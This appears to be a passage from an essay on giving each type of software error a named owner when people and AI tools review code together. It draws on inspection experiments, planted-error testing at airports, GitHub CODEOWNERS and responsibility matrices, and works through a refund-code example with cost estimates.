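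Overlap between reviewers can mislead in a similar way when they specialise. Researchers sometimes use overlap to estimate how many errors remain, a method called capture-recapture. If Ines and Oskar each find 20 errors and 10 are the same, Oskar has found half of Ines's errors. If he also found half of all the other errors, there are about 40 in total. But if Ines was told to look for missing values and Oskar for refund errors, they might have only one error in common because of those instructions, and the same calculation would give 400.

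Planted errors of each type would avoid these problems, as long as people and the AI review the code separately.

### Focused attention or reduced loafing

When dividing the errors among reviewers helps, there are two likely explanations. A reviewer who looks for one class of error has less to keep in mind and may notice more. Or the reviewer may try harder because nobody else has the same task, as Harkins and Petty's finding on duplicated contributions suggests.

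If assigning different errors helps by focusing reviewers' attention, Ines could read the code once for missing values and again for refund errors, and the company would not need a different person for each. If it helps by reducing loafing, each reviewer must believe that nobody else will look for their class of error, and a focused procedure may be unnecessary.

The inspection experiments cannot separate the two, because Porter and his colleagues changed several things at once. The fault-specific reviewers had a narrower task and a detailed procedure, and their teammates did not share their task. One finding gives a small clue. According to Regnell and colleagues, students who used fault-specific reading found more of the errors their procedures were designed for, and about as many of the others as students who used the other methods. If they had only shifted attention to the errors their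 procedures covered, they should have found fewer of the others. They may have worked harder, or the procedures may have saved them time.

To isolate the effect of step-by-step instructions, Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, had 43 graduate students read from particular perspectives, some with such instructions and others with only a short checklist for their perspective. They found no evidence that the instructions affected how many errors the students found or how quickly, and the students preferred the checklists. A company may therefore be able to leave out detailed instructions, but the experiment does not show that focus helps, because it had no group that read without a particular perspective.

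A third possible explanation is that developers in the Bosch experiment who read from a perspective may have made more effort because someone could check their individual work, as in the control-room experiments. They had to hand in what they had made along the way, such as test cases, and the researchers used this material to confirm that they had followed the method. Using the checklist produced no such record.

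Two experiments could separate the effect of focus from the effect of reduced loafing. In the first, everyone would work alone, half looking only for refund errors and half for errors of every kind. If the first half found more refund errors, reduced loafing could not be the reason, because no one had a colleague to rely on. In the second, everyone would look only for refund errors and believe that a colleague was reading the same code. Half would believe the colleague was also looking for refund errors, and half that the colleague was looking for something else. Everyone would have the same task, so if the second half found more, the likely reason would be that they felt more needed. In both experiments, everyone would hand in the same kind of working notes.

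### Errors that belong to nobody

When reviewers are assigned different classes of error, some errors fall outside all of them. Porter and Votta estimated that their three procedures covered only about half of the errors the checklist covered.

Reviewers who took their assignments literally could miss many errors. Suppose three reviewers look for everything and each independently finds 20% of the errors. Together they find about 49%. If each instead looks only for one assigned class, and the three classes make up half of all errors, even perfect reviewers would find only 50%.

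Porter's reviewers evidently also reported errors outside their assigned classes. On the water level document, the student teams who used fault-specific reading found an average of 57% of all known errors, more than their procedures seem to have covered. They had up to two hours for one document and good reason to write down whatever they noticed. But an engineer with twenty changes to review might see a problem in someone else's class and leave it for that reviewer, which would be another form of diffusion of responsibility.

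Other errors show up only when someone compares two parts of the work. In the refund case, one engineer could confirm that the code does what its author intended, and another could confirm that the finance document is clear and consistent, but neither would discover that the code breaks the rule. The Claude Code bug that Anthropic's reviewers missed was also this kind of error.

Dividing the work by class of error carries less of this risk than dividing it by file. Porter's reviewers each read the whole document, so any of them could notice that page 3 contradicted page 20. A reviewer who receives only half of the files can't notice a contradiction with the other half. But a reviewer who sees everything may still miss the contradiction. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo all the files in a change instead of one, it made even fewer of the points that people had made.

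Having the reviewers meet afterwards seems to help little. When the Lucent teams met, the developers found another 5% of the errors in the documents, but they omitted from the final list 6.7% that one of them had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that some reviewers let their colleagues talk them out of a real error, and that others forgot what they had found or could not reconstruct it.

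## How to assign an owner to each type of error

A company that wants to give each type of error an owner has to decide what the types are, who takes each one, and who takes the errors left over. Nobody has tested a complete procedure for this. The seven steps below have different amounts of support:

1. List error types by what a checker must examine to find them. (Inferred from the evidence.)
2. Plant errors of each type and measure how many each checker finds. (Tested in airport baggage screening, but not as a way to assign owners.)
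3. Name one person for each type, including the types that the AI checks. (Common practice. Its effect on missed errors is untested.)
4. Name an owner for errors that fit no type and for errors that cross types. (Inferred.)
5. Add a second, blinded check where it is worth the cost. (Experiments have tested blinded checks. Where to use them is inferred.)
6. Tell owners how many errors they personally found and missed. (Tested in the laboratory.)
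7. Reassign types when the AI, the work or the staff change. (Inferred.)

### Listing the types

The most important distinction is between type A errors, which are visible in the code, and type B errors, which depend on outside knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports small experiments in which Claude reviewed short programs that each contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in a list, in every run. For bugs that broke a professional convention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One program estimated interest rates with a method that bond markets don't use. Claude missed this in all five runs, each time raising a concern about how the data was sorted instead and declaring the program correct. Oskar faced much the same problem when the AI reviewer commented on a variable name and a missing value.

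A second AI may not help. In another of the experiments, four models from three families all missed a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Automatic tests based on the conventions caught every bug, although whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. The shop could turn its refund rule into a test that issues two partial refunds in a row. Someone would still have to own the rule, because the test becomes wrong when the finance department changes its policy.

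### Measuring each checker with planted errors

Airports have the best-established system for seeding errors. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the fake threat. The system records every hit and miss.

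*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake-threat events from 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores on the fake threats also caught more of the real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons.

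About 100 fake threats per screener were enough for a rough ranking. A score that affects someone's job should be more reliable, and reaching the highest reliability standard Buser and colleagues discuss took an average of 481 fake threats. Scores also became less informative as the average approached 90%, because most screeners were doing well. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

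A software team would struggle to collect that much data on people. If Oskar reviews 20 changes a day and 3% contain a planted error, he will see 100 planted errors in about eight months. If those errors are split evenly among six types, he will need about four years to see 100 of each. If he catches 14 out of 20 errors of one type, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The team could plant errors more often, hold occasional test sessions, or use the results to judge the whole team instead of individuals. It can test the AI reviewer on hundreds of faulty changes overnight.

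The kinds of errors planted matter as much as the number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. A test for code reviewers should therefore include missing safeguards as well as faulty lines. It should also include subtle errors, because most of the AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found more errors when they were blatant. Two reviewers trained specifically on machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors planted in such papers, so a tool's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it can find.

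If the shop planted only missing values, its engineers might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting refund errors. In the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. Extra trials with known targets helped them find more of the real ones. But when all the extra targets were of one kind, the students got no better at finding the other kind.

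The team should also include changes with no planted error, to measure false alarms. It should count an error as found only if the reviewer's comment identifies it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The researchers repeated the test with one check switched off at a time, which shows what each check adds to the others. The shop could likewise repeat its own test with the AI reviewer switched off. Planted errors must never reach customers, so the software that inserts them has to block each affected change until someone removes the error.

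### Naming owners, including for the AI's work

When a person does the checking, the owner will usually be whoever finds the most errors of that type and has time to look for them. When the AI does the checking, the owner is responsible for how well it performs. For example, Mara would own missing values. She would run the planted-error test after every update, notice if the AI lost access to a file it needs, and decide what to do when it fails. She could recheck the changes the AI had cleared since it last passed, and have Ines check for missing values by hand until it passes again.

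GitHub's settings make this owner more necessary. GitHub says every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, even if a company does not let Copilot approve anything. Engineers could easily read "ready to approve" as covering the refund rule. Limiting Copilot's approvals to certain files doesn't solve this, because one file may contain both missing values and refund errors. Mara would need to tell the engineers which types of error the tool has been shown to find.

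Some errors won't fit any type on the list, and others, like the Claude Code bug, only appear when several parts of a system interact. The shop needs an owner for each group. The owner of interaction errors has to examine or test the whole process from order to refund. The owner of errors that fit no type should be someone who can add a new type to the list and assign it to someone. In the table, this is Dana, who leads the team.

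| Error type | AI's role | Owner | Backup | Planted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values and crashes, visible in the code | Checks every change | Mara | Ines | Remove the code that handles an empty refund amount |
| Refund and pricing rules, checked against the finance document | Comments only | Oskar | Ines | Allow two partial refunds that exceed the payment |
| Database errors, checked against the structure of the stored data | Comments only | Ines | Oskar | Delete the records of pending refunds during an upgrade |
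| Permissions, checked against the list of what staff may do | Checks first, then the owner checks | Ines | Mara | Let support staff approve their own refunds |
| Interactions, checked by running the whole payment process | Comments, with access to all the related code | Oskar | Mara | Pay a refund twice when the bank is slow to respond |
| Anything else | Suggests types that may be missing from the list | Dana | Oskar | Promise the wrong refund date in a customer email |

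The backup takes over when the owner is away or wrote the change. Otherwise, the backup has no duty to look for that type of error, because two people who share a duty could each leave it to the other.

### Where a second check is worth its cost

Suppose one in 50 changes to the refund code contains a refund error, and each error that escapes review costs the shop €5,000 on average. If the AI finds 5% of these errors and Oskar finds 70%, 28.5% escape. An independent second reviewer who also finds 70% would catch about 70% of those, or 20% of all refund errors. This would save an average of €20 per change, enough to pay for 20 minutes of an engineer who costs €60 an hour. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as Oskar and catches only half as many of the remaining ones, the saving would pay for ten minutes.

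Together, the AI and one human reviewer would overlook only 1.5% of missing values. Even if one in ten changes contained a missing value and each one overlooked cost €500, a second human check would save about 50 cents per change.

A partial check can also be worthwhile. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for one wrong figure in a draft. Each lookup took three minutes, a complete check took nine lookups, and each missed error meant ten lost hours. Checking everything was therefore better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. But with a single lookup the reviewer caught 32% of the errors, because it often picked the right figure to check. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup took about four minutes less per draft than checking everything or nothing, including the time lost to missed errors. The detection rates come from only 25 faulty drafts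 for each number of lookups, and human reviewers may be worse at guessing where to look. Still, a second engineer could reasonably check just the few lines that calculate the refund limit.

The second engineer should submit their findings before seeing Oskar's comments or the AI's. Cymek found no sign of loafing in blinded second checks, although her experiment could have missed a moderate amount. Oskar remains the owner, and he decides with Dana which changes need a second check.

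### Feedback and reassignment

In the control-room experiments, people who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone. An owner's feedback should cover the planted errors and the real ones that customers or colleagues found later. It should list the errors the owner missed, since Oskar can't learn what he overlooked from a score of 14 out of 20. The company shouldn't use the scores to set pay until they are based on hundreds of planted errors.

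Planted errors may also keep reviewers expecting real ones. Becker and colleagues concluded that their extra trials worked mainly because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. An engineer who hasn't seen a refund error for a year may stop expecting one, and a planted error every few weeks could prevent that. However, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake one. An engineer who finds the planted error in a change might likewise stop looking for a real one.

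The list needs revising whenever something changes what a checker can find. When Anthropic tested two versions of its model on the Claude Code bug, only the newer one found it, so after an update the company can sometimes reassign a type of error from people to the AI. An update can also make the AI worse at finding a type it used to handle well. The company should rerun the planted-error test after each update and whenever the finance rules change, and should name a new owner before the old one leaves.

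### When one owner beats two reviewers

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the AI found 5% of type B errors, such as refund errors, and each engineer's detection rate fell from 70% to 40% after the AI was added. The table compares that pair with other arrangements, assuming everyone misses errors independently.

| Who checks for type B errors, besides the AI | Type B errors missed |
|---|---|
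| One owner at 60% | 38% |
| Two slackened reviewers at 40% | 34% |
| One owner at 70% | 29% |
| One owner at 70% and a colleague at 40% | 17% |
| Two diligent reviewers at 70% | 9% |

A single owner does better than two reviewers who have slackened only if the owner finds more than 64% of the errors, which is what the two find together without the AI (1 − 0.6²). The AI doesn't change this threshold, because it catches 5% in every arrangement. An owner who finds 70% of the errors still finds far fewer than two diligent reviewers do.

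Assigning an owner helps only a little if the second reviewer stops reading, but much more if the second reviewer continues. Suppose Oskar becomes the owner and finds 70% of refund errors, while Ines still finds 40% in her ordinary reading. Together with the AI, they miss half as many as before. Even if the owner found only 60%, the two reviewers would do better than when both had slackened, as long as the colleague found more than 10%.

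These figures assume that naming Oskar as owner brings him back to 70%. The feedback experiments suggest that people can return to the level they reach alone, but they didn't test ownership of an error type. If people catch few errors alone, one owner is a poor substitute for two checkers. In Cymek's blinded image experiment, people searching alone found only 40% of the targets. At that rate, a pair would do worse than one owner only if each partner found less than about 23%.

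### What existing tools leave unassigned

Many software projects already assign owners to files rather than error types. On GitHub, a project can keep a "CODEOWNERS" file that lists people or teams beside the files they own. GitHub then sends the owners a review request for any change to those files, and the project can require an owner's approval.

GitHub's *About code owners* describes several ways in which a file can end up with less protection than its managers expect:

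- If a file has several owners, one approval is enough, so each owner can leave the review to another.
- If two lines in the list match the same file, only the later one counts. Adding an owner for all JavaScript files can therefore remove those files from someone else.
- GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, and doesn't assign an owner who no longer has access to the project.

A newer GitHub option lets companies require approvals from particular teams when certain files change. *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for changes to login code. This prevents a change from bypassing the team, but it doesn't determine which member looks for which error. The rule also depends on which files change, and a refund error could be in a file that nobody associates with refunds, such as a program that retries failed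 payments overnight.

Owners often take no recorded part in reviewing changes to their files. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found CODEOWNERS files in 675 of the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub. They checked one recent change to an owned file in each of 162 projects. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged only about 40% of these changes, though many of the projects may not have required an owner's approval.

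Named owners became more active when a project adopted the file, and over the next year they did more review work on each pull request. Developers who had written much of the code did less. They may have sensibly handed the work over, or they may have stopped looking because someone else was the named owner. Lulla and colleagues did not measure missed errors, so their results do not show whether the change made the code safer.

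A responsibility matrix is more flexible. The most common version, RACI, shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* allows only one accountable person per row. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* has the same rule but assigns tasks to roles, so a company that follows it still has to record who currently holds each role.

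The rows of a responsibility chart usually list tasks. If one row is "review changes to the payment software" and Oskar is accountable for it, the chart is complete, but it doesn't show whether anyone compares the code with the finance document. Using error types as the rows would solve this. The company could then list the AI reviewer as checking for missing values and Mara as accountable for that check. These charts are widely used, but that isn't evidence that they reduce the number of escaped errors.

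### Gaps and "not my job"

Ownership can lose its benefit if even a fairly small share of errors fits no owner's description. Suppose Oskar finds 70% of the type B errors that fit his description, and only the AI looks for the other type B errors. If those others make up more than about 9% of type B errors, this arrangement misses more errors than the two slackened reviewers did. A company that assigns owners by type could therefore end up worse off unless someone also owns the errors that fit no description.

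*Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice*, a review of research on how healthcare teams work, links unclear roles to both duplicated and missed tasks, but also describes overlapping roles and disputes over boundaries as a persistent problem. Companies should expect to revise their list of error types, especially after an error goes uncaught and two owners each thought it belonged to the other.

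To discourage owners from ignoring problems in each other's areas, the company can require each owner to search for one type of error but report any type they notice. Ines doesn't have to search for refund errors, but if she notices one, she has to tell Oskar and block the change until he replies. The company could test this by occasionally planting an obvious refund error in a change that Ines is reviewing for database errors. If she regularly says nothing, assigning her a type of error has made her less useful than an ordinary second reviewer.

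### Overload and lost overlap

Assigning each type of error to one owner can concentrate work on a few people. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed online discussions in which programmers complained about reviewing large amounts of AI-written code. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each pull request needs one reviewer, each person reviews five a day. But if each reviewer owns one type of error and any pull request could contain every type, all six have to look at all 30.

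Software can send each owner only the changes that seem relevant, but if it wrongly leaves one out, the only person who would have looked for the error doesn't see that change. Baltes and colleagues also found teams that limit changes to 500 lines or make authors review their own code before anyone else does. These measures reduce every owner's work without keeping any changes from them.

Moving work to less busy people is difficult when they lack experience. Rigby and colleagues ran a trial at Meta in which the software that suggests reviewers favored people with fewer reviews to do. Code authors chose these people when they had reasonable expertise, but otherwise often chose someone more experienced. An owner's backup therefore needs practice before the owner is overloaded, for example by handling that type of error one week in every six.

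This rotation also helps with the loss of overlap. When only Oskar looks for refund errors, any kind he doesn't recognise will get through every time. A backup with different experience might notice it, and so might a second reviewer who checks a random sample of the changes Oskar approved.

### Owners without time or authority

An owner who can't stop a faulty change is only there to take the blame. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's related idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which blame for a system's failure falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over it. Mara would be in this position if she answered for the AI reviewer's mistakes but her manager could update the reviewer without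 telling her.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes giving each important area of a software system a "responsibility anchor", a person or role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. By this standard, Oskar can own refund errors only if he can block a release, get the finance rule from the people who wrote it, and refuse other work when he has too many changes to check.

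Oskar's manager may not want him to be able to hold up a release over a minor doubt. The manager could keep the right to overrule him, as long as the company records each time this happens. If the manager overrules Oskar's objection to a refund error and the error reaches customers, the manager answers for it. If the company gives Oskar no time to check for refund errors, whoever decided how he spends his time should own those errors.
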